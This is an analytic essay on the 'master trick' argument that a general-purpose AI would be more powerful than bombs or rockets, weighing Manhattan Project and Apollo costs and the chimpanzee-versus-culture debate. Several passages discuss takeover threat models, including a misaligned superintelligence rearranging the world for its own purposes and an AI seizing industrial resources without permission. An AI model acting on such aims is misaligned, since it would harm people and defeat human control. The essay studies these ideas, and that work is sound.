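# The "master trick" argument: would a general-purpose mind be the most powerful technology humans could build?

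## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Supporters of the "master trick" argument claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) able to think about anything a person can think about would be the most powerful technology humans could build, ahead of nuclear weapons, spacecraft or any other single tool. They call thinking the master trick because people used it to acquire all their other tricks, including nuclear weapons and spacecraft. On this view, a machine that could think this way could do the work behind any of those inventions, and could do many such jobs at once.

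The argument is about what such a machine could do and leaves open what it would do. Writers who fear that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe often use the argument as a premise, but they need other premises to show that such a powerful machine would be dangerous.

### Minds, tools and power

A *general-purpose mind* is a system that can learn and carry out nearly any task that needs thought, at least as well as a capable human. A *narrow system* handles one kind of task, however well. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Programs that predict the shapes of proteins are also narrow, though they are very useful to biologists.

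The word "learn" matters in the first definition. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody is born knowing how to build a moon rocket. Genes could not have supplied the knowledge, because none of our distant ancestors ever worked with one. Mice can learn too, such as how to get through a maze, but humans can learn more complicated and stranger things. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system's generality should be judged by how much it learns rather than how much it knows, a test that an encyclopedia fails because it learns nothing.

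Psychologists use "general intelligence" differently, to mean the *g-factor*, a quantity they infer from how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. In one set of school results, for example, marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67. The reference entry *General intelligence* sets this meaning aside for AI. The master trick argument depends on differences like the one between a human and a mouse, which are much larger than the differences between students that the g-factor describes.

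*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an artificial general-purpose mind at about human level, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes, and then criticises, the common picture in which narrow AI ranks below humans, AGI roughly level with them and superintelligence above them. One difficulty is that a system can do many things without doing them well. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, interviewed on EconTalk in 2023, thought that year's chatbots were arguably more general than the vast majority of people but lacked intelligence, because they were unreliable and made up sources. He was willing to call them AGIs in "beta form", but someone who requires an expert's reliability would not.

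A *superintelligence* greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields it would have to excel in. Under his definition, it could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. The definition excludes corporations and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time.

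That leaves *power*, the ability to change the world as intended. The word covers at least three things that can vary separately:

- *Range* is how many different things an agent or a tool can do. A pocket knife has more range than a scalpel, and a person with a library and a workshop has far more than either.
- *Magnitude* is how large a single effect can be. A hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, and it can do almost nothing else.
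- *Leverage* is how much something helps to make further tools. A lathe shapes metal parts for other machines, including other lathes, and no single thing it does looks impressive.

### The premises

The argument has four premises.

1. Minds designed every technology that humans have had, and minds ran it.
2. An artificial general-purpose mind could do what those minds did.
3. People could copy such a mind and speed it up, so it could do many such tasks at once.
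4. Whatever can produce every tool is more powerful than any one of them.

It follows that an artificial general-purpose mind would be more powerful than any single tool, the hydrogen bomb included.

Premise 1 is a claim about history that covers both design and operation. A rocket needs engineers to design it and people to plan the flight, read the instruments and decide what to do when a valve sticks. Premise 2 applies this record to a machine. It covers the work that needs thought: the calculations, the drawings, the instructions to the workshop and the diagnosis of a failed test.

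Premise 3 matters more than it seems to. The atomic bomb and the rockets that went to the Moon were built by large organisations with specialists in dozens of fields. An artificial mind at human level could learn to do any one job in such a project, but by itself it would be only one more member of staff. Copies of it would do the other jobs. The human-level version of the argument therefore needs all four premises. Without the third, it supports only the conclusion that an AGI would be as useful as a versatile colleague.

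The other half of the premise is speed. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers loosely adapted from one of Bostrom's later books, illustrates it with a machine that has Einstein's ability and, like him, makes one revolutionary discovery every five years. On a computer two hundred times faster, the same program would have exactly the same thoughts but make about one such discovery a week. The FAQ adds that a single Einstein, at ordinary speed, was enough to lay the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons.

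The superhuman version adds the premise that a mind could think far better than the best humans, and that this would produce results human-level thinkers could not reach, or not in any useful time. Someone who accepts this premise can rely less on copying. Bostrom, for example, thinks it may be efficient to concentrate the available computing power in a single intellect.

Premise 4 ranks the technologies, and its "more powerful" refers most directly to range and leverage. Magnitude matters less directly, since a mind can destroy a city only by using something it has made or taken over. In the human-level version of the argument, the mind matches the bomb by building one, while in the superhuman version it might build something that defeats the bomb.

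### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

Most published versions of the argument are about a superhuman mind. The ideas behind it are about as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing was talking about who would end up in control, and in the quoted passage he doesn't compare thinking machines with other inventions.

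The British statistician I. J. Good came closer to one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought money alone would then get engineers to the level of a baby, and a little more money to that of the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. At that point people could hand over "all the most difficult problems of science", and medicine would advance greatly every month while human scientists played a secondary role. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

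In the same essay, Good expected the machines to be so closely linked that whether to count them as one or several would be a matter of definition. He considered this an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate by speech, which is slow. This is an early form of premise 3. He also allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, in which case computers would be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information, translating and writing uninspired poetry. He thought the main hope of explosive progress would then be specially bred men and women of genius. So he saw greater intelligence as the source of explosive progress, and machines as the most likely way to get it.

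Later writers keep returning to a passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that others have since renamed the process "the Singularity".

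In the terms set out above, Good's argument is about leverage. Out of everything such a machine could do, he picks one task, designing machines, because success at it improves the designer. His sentence about the last invention applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so he did not assume that a powerful machine would lead to a good outcome. But he did not treat its power as a reason to hold back either, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes this forecast along with the rest.

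The comparison with other technologies comes from Bostrom. He wrote that superintelligence would speed up every other field, because it would be better at research than any human and possibly better than all humans together. In his view, people misunderstand it if they think of it as one more tool that adds a little to what humans can already do. He thought it would probably use mature molecular manufacturing (a hypothetical technology for building objects molecule by molecule) to develop, among other things, very powerful computers, ways to end ageing and disease, space travel with probes that reproduce themselves, and weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power".

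In Bostrom's account, weapons and spacecraft are among the things a superintelligence could produce, so asking whether AI is a bigger invention than the atomic bomb is like comparing a factory with one of its products. He also gives premise 3 its modern form. Artificial minds are software, so once the first exists and the hardware is available, each further copy costs next to nothing. He doubts that "tool" is the right word, because a general superintelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans. For reasons like these, he warns against predicting its arrival from the history of earlier technological breakthroughs.

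Hoel put the same thought more bluntly in conversation with the economist Russ Roberts on EconTalk. He called atom bombs an "inconsequential downstream effect" of being intelligent enough to build them. He said a chess program is no threat because it has learned only chess, and that he worries about a system that is both general and intelligent. Shortly before, in *I Am Bing, and I Am Evil*, he had presented AGI as the third threat to the whole species, after the atom bomb and climate change. That piece treats the bomb and AGI as the same kind of threat and does not make the master trick argument.

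Hoel also argues that earlier machines are a poor guide to AI. Roberts's listeners may hear warnings about AI and think of the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. Hoel replies that those machines surpassed people in strength and dexterity, but humans conquered the world through intelligence, in which no machine had yet surpassed them. His argument does not depend on machines being conscious. He doubts that there is anything it is like to be a language model, but he regards intelligence as a functional concept, so a system that reliably acts intelligently is intelligent. Premise 2 requires only intelligence in this sense, because a bridge carries the same traffic whether or not its designer was conscious.

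Yudkowsky and Soares's account of learning explains how one mind can have so much range. They also try to say what it would mean for a mind to be much smarter than its opponents. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of the supplement, starts with chess. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, can start a game against an ordinary player without one of his rooks and will probably still win, because his better thinking makes up for the missing piece. The number of pieces he can give up and still win is a rough measure of how much better he thinks.

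Yudkowsky and Soares then borrow an idea from finance. Most traders cannot predict whether a heavily traded share will rise or fall tomorrow, because others have already traded on anything those traders know. Yudkowsky and Soares generalise this idea by calling Alice "instrumentally efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which she is failing to pursue her goals. Carlsen is efficient in this sense relative to most chess players, who do better to doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks like a blunder. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. A superintelligence, as the two writers conceive it, would be efficient relative to humans in practically every domain, not only in chess as Stockfish is.

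The definition is relative and does not require perfect knowledge. In the example given with the definition, aliens with thousands of years more science than humanity still could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate would be wrong, but no human could predict whether it would be too high or too low.

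## Does a mind that could build bombs and rockets outrank bombs and rockets?

According to premise 4, something that can produce every tool is more powerful than any one of them. The reasoning resembles what decision theorists call *dominance*, where one option is at least as good as another in every situation and better in some. If a general-purpose mind can build a hydrogen bomb, its owner can have it build one and then do anything a bomb's owner can do. The mind's owner could also ask it for a rocket or a vaccine, which a bomb can't provide. The same comparison seems to work for every other tool, so the mind would be more powerful than any of them.

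A mind that could build bombs and rockets would still have to build them before using them. Similarly, someone who knows how to build a house still needs somewhere to sleep tonight. Making a tool takes time and resources, so being able to make it is worth less than having it.

A little notation shows how much less. Let V(t) be the value of having tool t today, c(t) the cost of making it and d(t) the number of years that takes. Let r be the fraction of its value that a tool keeps for each year its owner has to wait, so r lies between 0 and 1. Then for every tool t that a mind M can make,

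V(M) ≥ V(t) × r^d(t) − c(t)

where r^d(t) means r raised to the power d(t). Take a tool worth 100 today that costs 30 and takes four years to make, and suppose each year of waiting removes a tenth of its value. After four years about 66 of the 100 are left, and subtracting the cost leaves 36. The dominance reasoning therefore guarantees that the mind is worth at least 36, but premise 4 needs more than 100.

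The mind may still be worth more than 100, because it can do other things as well. A bomb is useless in an epidemic, for example. The mind's owner can wait to see what problems come up before choosing a tool, and that flexibility has a value of its own. But the argument from flexibility is not an argument from dominance, and its strength depends on how many tools the mind can make, how fast and at what price.

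The gap nearly closes for some tools. A mind that can write a tax program could have one ready this afternoon for the price of the electricity, so it almost dominates the program. The gap is wider for tools made of steel and concrete. If nobody will pay c(t), the mind cannot make the tool at all, however good its plans are. Even if somebody pays, a weapon that arrives in three years is useless to someone whose enemy attacks next week.

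### The ranking depends on the kind of power

A bomb that already exists outranks a mind without one in magnitude, because the bomb can destroy a city today and the mind cannot match that until somebody builds what it designs. In the meantime, the bomb's owner could destroy the computers the mind runs on.

The mind ranks higher on range and leverage. Cost and delay hardly matter in this comparison, because a bomb will never make a vaccine or a lathe, however much money or time is spent. Bombs have slightly more range than their one physical effect suggests, since states that own them gain influence over others without setting one off. But making a threat and judging how far to push it still takes a mind.

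Scarcity complicates the ranking. Diamonds cost more than water, even though nobody can live without water. Economists' usual explanation is that water is plentiful, so one more litre adds little. Human-level minds are plentiful too. A government that already employs thousands of engineers gains little from one more, and would gain far more military strength from its first nuclear weapon. Premise 4 is plausible for minds taken together but false, at least on magnitude, for one extra human-level mind. This is another reason the human-level argument needs premise 3.

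### What the atomic bomb cost

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, gives real values for c(t) and d(t). It cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or $30 billion in 2012 prices. Higher totals, such as the $2.2 billion in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, appear to include spending in 1946. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, reproduces a breakdown by site that also appears in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

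| Item | Cost (millions of dollars at the time) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium plants) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (design laboratory) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced the nuclear material, and 4% to Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked.

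The staffing was just as lopsided. According to a once-secret personnel report cited in Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944. The report's graph shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos. The project also had to keep replacing workers who left, about 20% a month among the builders at Hanford. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended, or one American in 250. Atomic Archive compares the size of the workforce and plant, which the government revealed in August 1945, to that of the American car industry.

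J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress that year that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

Los Alamos and the other research line come to less than 8% of the total, but that figure understates how much was spent on thinking. Wellerstein points out that physicists all over the world knew the basic science before Hiroshima. The hard and secret part was the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants. People had to work all of that out, and much of the cost of doing so is presumably included in the totals for Oak Ridge and Hanford.

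The Los Alamos figure also includes more than thinking. Another set of accounts divides each site's spending into "plant" and "operations". Wellerstein's best guess is that "plant" meant construction and large one-off purchases. Plant made up 73% of the whole budget, half of the Los Alamos budget and, oddly, 91% of the research line. These accounts don't show how much was spent on thinking. If thinking made up 8% of the cost, making it free would have cut the bill from $1.9 billion to about $1.7 billion. If it made up 30%, a share picked only for illustration, the bill would still have been $1.3 billion.

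Better thinking might also have reduced the project's other costs. The project built its heavy water plants in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors didn't work, and made no large-scale use of the heavy water during the war. The two biggest uranium plants used different processes, and each took about a quarter of the budget. A designer who could have predicted what would work might have built much less, though nobody knows how much.

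The Soviet bomb project is a rough test of how much work remains when others have already done some of the thinking. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord documented how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Soviet engineers also knew from August 1945 that a bomb was possible. Yet Wellerstein has seen estimates that their project used about 600,000 people, somewhat more than the American one. The estimates are second-hand, and Soviet labour differed from American labour in many ways, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it suggests that the Soviet Union still had to do most of the industrial work despite having stolen designs.

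Germany had the opposite problem. Wellerstein thinks its scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, despite several mistakes, but they never came close to turning that understanding into an industrial programme.

The same figures also offer some support for premise 4. The project went from little more than work on paper in late 1942 to usable weapons in less than three years. Brookings puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 prices, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks during the war. A great power could afford c(t) without much strain. Most of the money went into a production system rather than individual weapons. The first test took place on July 16, 1945, and American aircraft had dropped two more bombs by August 9. Since the high cost and long delay were mostly for the first bomb, a mind with access to existing plants could build another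 at much lower cost and with much less delay.

### What the Moon landings cost

Project Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon six times. It cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 prices, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Of this, $9.4 billion went to rockets, $8.1 billion to spacecraft, $5.2 billion to ground facilities, salaries and overhead, and the remaining $3.1 billion to development and operations.

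Apollo's "R&D" figure greatly overstates the share of spending that went to thinking. *A new accounting for Apollo*, by the space policy analyst Casey Dreier, lists $20.6 billion as direct "R&D", which is 80% of the total, compared with 4% for research and development in the Manhattan Project's accounts. NASA's label covers building the rockets and spacecraft as well as designing them, so the difference doesn't mean that Apollo involved twenty times as much thought per dollar. Engine development, which sounds closer to design, came to $880 million, or about 3%, and some of that presumably paid for hardware too.

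The staffing figures have a similar problem, because they don't separate design engineers from machinists. The NASA history *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, available from Apollo Explorer, lists 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centres and 10,000 in universities at Apollo's peak, including those working on other NASA programmes. University researchers were about 2% of the total, but the industrial workforce also included design engineers, whom the history does not count separately.

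Apollo also needed new facilities. NASA spent more than $2.2 billion on them over the decade, including a new centre near Houston and a 36-storey building in Florida for assembling the rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. It had spent 90% of that before 1966. The first Moon landing came in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy's decision.

Apollo also needed political support. In *Managing America to the Moon*, Lambright finds it remarkable that Apollo kept that support long enough to reach Kennedy's goal. James Webb, NASA's administrator, spent seven years bargaining with Congress and two presidents to keep the program funded. Persuasion takes thought, so a capable artificial mind might be good at it. But Congress could still have refused, and better rocket designs would not have replaced the money.

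Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, might show how far accumulated knowledge cuts the cost of getting there. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo at about $290 billion up to its first landing and projects about $105 billion for Artemis, both in 2025 prices. Some of that saving of almost two thirds may come from sixty years of better engineering, but the Artemis figure covers only spending from 2017 and is still a projection. NASA is also in less of a hurry. Artemis had not landed anyone by March 2026, when Dreier made the comparison, although it had already been running for about as long as Apollo took to reach the Moon.

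Taken literally, premise 4 fails for both projects if the mind starts with only its own thinking. It is much more plausible if the mind can draw on an industrial economy and people willing to pay. A supporter could correctly reply that earlier minds designed that economy too, but they needed centuries to do it. A new artificial mind could avoid that delay only by inheriting what they built, and it would still have to get permission to use it, or take it.

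### Comparing minds with nuclear weapons

Many supporters compare abilities rather than cost. Unlike a bomb, an artificial mind could choose a target, copy itself and design a better bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post about his book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the general point that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself. A printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He concludes that AI is an agent rather than a tool.

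Designing a better bomb is a form of leverage, which premise 4 covers, and copying falls under premise 3. Choosing targets is less straightforward, because if power is the ability to change the world as intended, it matters whose intentions we mean. A mind that picks its own targets is more powerful than a bomb, but its owner may be less powerful than a bomb's owner, because a bomb goes where its owner sends it.

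On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares argued that developers grow AI systems through training and have very little ability to make them care about good things. In his view, a much smarter system with strange drives would rearrange the world for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. Warheads have no purposes, so the danger from them depends on accidents and on the people in charge. If Soares is right about training, minds are harder to control than bombs, but that doesn't show they are more powerful.

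Another objection to Harari's use of the word "agent", made in Electe's company newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, is that it excuses the people who actually decide. When software spreads outrage because outrage brings in revenue, the newsletter argues, executives chose revenue as the goal, and the remedy is to change their incentives. Harari could accept this and keep his main point, because the software can still choose the means, and a general-purpose mind might find means that nobody in the company had thought of.

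A stronger objection is that claims about what a superintelligence could do are inferences, because nobody has ever seen one. The atomic bomb's power is a matter of record, because it destroyed two cities in August 1945.

The best reply is that the atomic bomb, too, was inferred before it was demonstrated. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Hatz describes how scientists who knew that a bomb was possible in theory were already trying to control or prevent it between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945. Anyone who insisted on a demonstration first would have missed the chance to join those efforts.

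This reply has some force, but Szilard is one success selected from many forecasts. Good's guess of 1978 for explosive progress by machines was wrong. Also, by 1939 physicists had measured the energy released when a uranium atom splits, but nobody has a comparable measurement of what extra intelligence would achieve. The human-level version of the argument is stronger, because large numbers of human minds with large budgets have already built the bomb.

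Other critics worry about how the comparison affects policy. The critics Hatz surveys object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private organisations do much of the research and that experts disagree about the risks. Supporters of the master trick argument also say that a bomb is narrow and a general-purpose mind is not, but they conclude from this that AI is the more powerful technology. They could be right even if, as the critics conclude, nuclear policy is a poor model for AI.

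The choice of comparison seems to have a real but limited effect on people's policy views. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* He files nuclear weapons under "critical strategic asset", in the same broad group as "the new electricity". In his view an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but it can affect policy from agenda-setting to court decisions. He cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. Most of the second group still preferred law-and-order policies, though by a smaller majority.

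Hatz replies to the critics that many uses of the nuclear comparison don't require AI to resemble a bomb. One such use draws on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. One of the works she reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will likewise consider an AI agreement unfair if it locks in one country's lead. This lesson is about how governments behave, so it would apply to any technology they fight over.

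*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the comparison with nuclear weapons on weaker grounds. It grants that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly but uses nuclear arms control anyway, partly because AI researchers already have shared intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions make the paper easier to follow, but they aren't evidence that the two technologies are alike. Another reason it gives is that nuclear weapons and military AI pose comparable risks to human existence, which critics dispute.

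Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine the weapons comparison with the master trick argument. They accept electricity and the printing press as useful starting points for comparison, but say these leave out the danger to national security, and they find nuclear, chemical and biological technologies a more productive comparison. They also apply the claim about leverage to weapons, arguing that superintelligence would be more than one new weapon because it would speed up the invention of every later one. When they discuss how to control superintelligence, they compare advanced AI chips with uranium, as a scarce input that governments can track.

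A critic quoted on the blog Making Science Public (2024) predicts that rules inspired by nuclear controls will protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI. The comparison with uranium is the best reply to the claim about prevention, since chips are also physical goods that governments can count. But the critic may be right about competition, because rules that restrict access to chips could well favour the companies that already have them.

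*Superintelligence Strategy* centres on a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The older doctrine deters states from using weapons they already have, while under the new scheme states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat to work early because they think a state with sole possession of superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. In the notation used above, the scheme depends on both the time needed to build the mind and d(t), the time the mind needs to turn its designs into weapons. Until those weapons exist, rivals can still stop the project with ordinary missiles and hackers. If a superintelligence could shorten d(t) to a few weeks, rivals would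 have to notice the project and act before the system was finished.

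## Did intelligence give humans their power?

Premise 1 holds that minds designed and ran every technology humans have had. People undoubtedly designed the rockets that went to the Moon, but there is disagreement about what enabled them to do it. Supporters of the master trick argument usually credit human intelligence, and their main evidence is that humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. The main rival explanation is that people have built up knowledge and passed it on over thousands of generations. If that is right, a machine could be as clever as any human and still achieve very little, like a clever person with nobody to learn from.

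### The comparison with chimpanzees

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) that humans control the planet because intelligence lets them build technology and get what they want. He summarized the argument as "Humans go to the moon, chimps don't." Yudkowsky and Soares call the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Humanity's Special Power".

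According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), over a few million years our ancestors developed upright posture, opposable thumbs and, crucially, fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation that led to a great leap in cognitive ability. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If a modest change in brains gave humans that power, machines that improved on human intelligence might put humans in the gorillas' position.

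Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet is an AI researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky says human brains work much better than other primate brains in a very wide range of environments, including many that evolution never prepared them for. For example, people can walk on the Moon, which an octopus can't do. He also says that somebody in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how temperature relates to pressure. He thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans is similar to the gap between people in 1517 and people today, but much larger.

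The air conditioner is an awkward example for his argument, because people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017 but lacked the physics developed over the next five hundred years.

Some figures in Bostrom's book raise the same difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy took about 224,000 years to double in the time of hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Farmers and factory workers had much the same brains, yet doubling became about 144 times faster. Bostrom attributes the change to larger, denser populations, which produced more ideas, spread them faster and allowed some people to specialise. In his account, better brains made this accumulation of ideas possible. In an earlier essay, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

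So Bostrom already gives culture a large role. The harder questions are whether general cleverness or some narrower ability made culture possible, and how much difference more cleverness makes once a culture exists.

### Davis's objection

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out most of the history of brains. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, without a spectacular gain in power. Davis reads Bostrom as expecting a superintelligence to stand to humans as a human stands to a mouse. He asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since mice get along perfectly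 well even though elephants have far larger brains.

If Davis is right, power stayed nearly flat through a very long period of brain evolution and then rose sharply. That looks like a threshold, but we can't infer from a threshold what happens beyond it. Learning to read gives a child access to a whole library, but learning to read twice as fast doesn't give the child access to more books. More intelligence might keep bringing large gains in power, or humans might already have most of the benefit.

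MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from February 2015, denies that Bostrom claimed an exact correspondence. It argues that humans aren't all-powerful either, but they have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over humans. The reply adds that machines could surpass people in ways, such as speed, that have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains, so there is no special reason to expect the gap between AI and humans to resemble the gap between elephants and mice.

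This is a fair answer to the elephant example, but it also weakens the supporters' own evidence. If differences between animals are a poor guide to AI, so is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The comparison would then show only that a small change in brains can lead to an enormous change in power.

### Cumulative culture

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that grow over generations because people learn from one another and add to what they learn. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the psychologist Michael Tomasello all treat it as central to explaining human success. Henrich describes a feedback loop. Once a group has useful know-how, natural selection favours people who are good at learning it. Better learners then accumulate more know-how, which strengthens the selection for learning. On this account, brains matter a great deal, mainly because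 they let people learn what others already know.

Stranded European explorers are often used to show the importance of inherited knowledge. Harvard Magazine (2023) quotes a researcher who points out that explorers stuck in places like the Arctic or Australia often couldn't find food, travel or make clothes, while local people had lived there for thousands of years without difficulty. Both groups had human brains, so brains can't explain why only one of them could cope. The difference was that the locals had inherited the relevant knowledge.

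Chollet goes further in his own summary of his essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He says that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the bottleneck is now our environment rather than our brains. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's view in 2009. Chollet's evidence includes feral children, who grow up without human company and, he says, never develop human intelligence.

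Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop properly without light, yet nobody concludes that light contains the instructions for seeing. Every ancestral child had light and other people around, so evolution could rely on both. This answers the feral children example fairly well, because we can't tell from their fate how much of an adult's intelligence comes from culture. It doesn't explain the example of the explorers, who had normal childhoods and fully developed minds.

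The timing of humans' rise to power also supports the cultural explanation. In a passage from *Sapiens* that Farnam Street quotes, Harari writes that early humans did not stand out from other animals for countless generations. He thinks *Homo sapiens* came to rule the world by cooperating flexibly with huge numbers of strangers. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, claimed that people 20,000 years ago were closer in capabilities to chimpanzees than to people with the internet. Another replied that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But those humans had culture too, including fire and clothing.

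According to the same notes, changes specific to storing and communicating information, rather than general intelligence, could have improved the transmission of culture. Psychologists have tried to test this by giving apes and young children the same problems.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or picking the larger of two amounts. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what another person saw or intended.

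If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin in both areas. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, they should have led only on the social tasks.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
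| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, the skill that cumulative culture depends on. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that an analysis of how the scores varied together found no general factor. They conclude that the results don't fit the idea that humans differ from apes only in "cerebral horsepower".

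The results are less decisive than that conclusion suggests. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and averaged ten. A toddler who already matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical problems may well have a general advantage that shows more clearly later. Herrmann and colleagues think older children pull ahead because they use their social skills to absorb their culture. That is plausible, but a test of two-year-olds can't distinguish that explanation from faster learning of every kind. Some tasks also had very few trials, with three for the demonstration task and only one for the stick task. This makes the scores noisy and any general factor harder to detect.

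Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that a general ability to understand unseen causes, including other people's intentions, sets humans apart. The children beat the apes on most tasks about hidden causes, such as finding a reward by its noise. Such a general ability would be much broader than copying, and closer to what supporters of the master trick argument mean by intelligence.

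The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with people who fed and cared for them, and they still learned very little from demonstrations. Together with the explorers' struggle to find food without the culture they needed, this suggests that human power depends on both a brain that can absorb culture and a culture to absorb.

### Group size and lost skills

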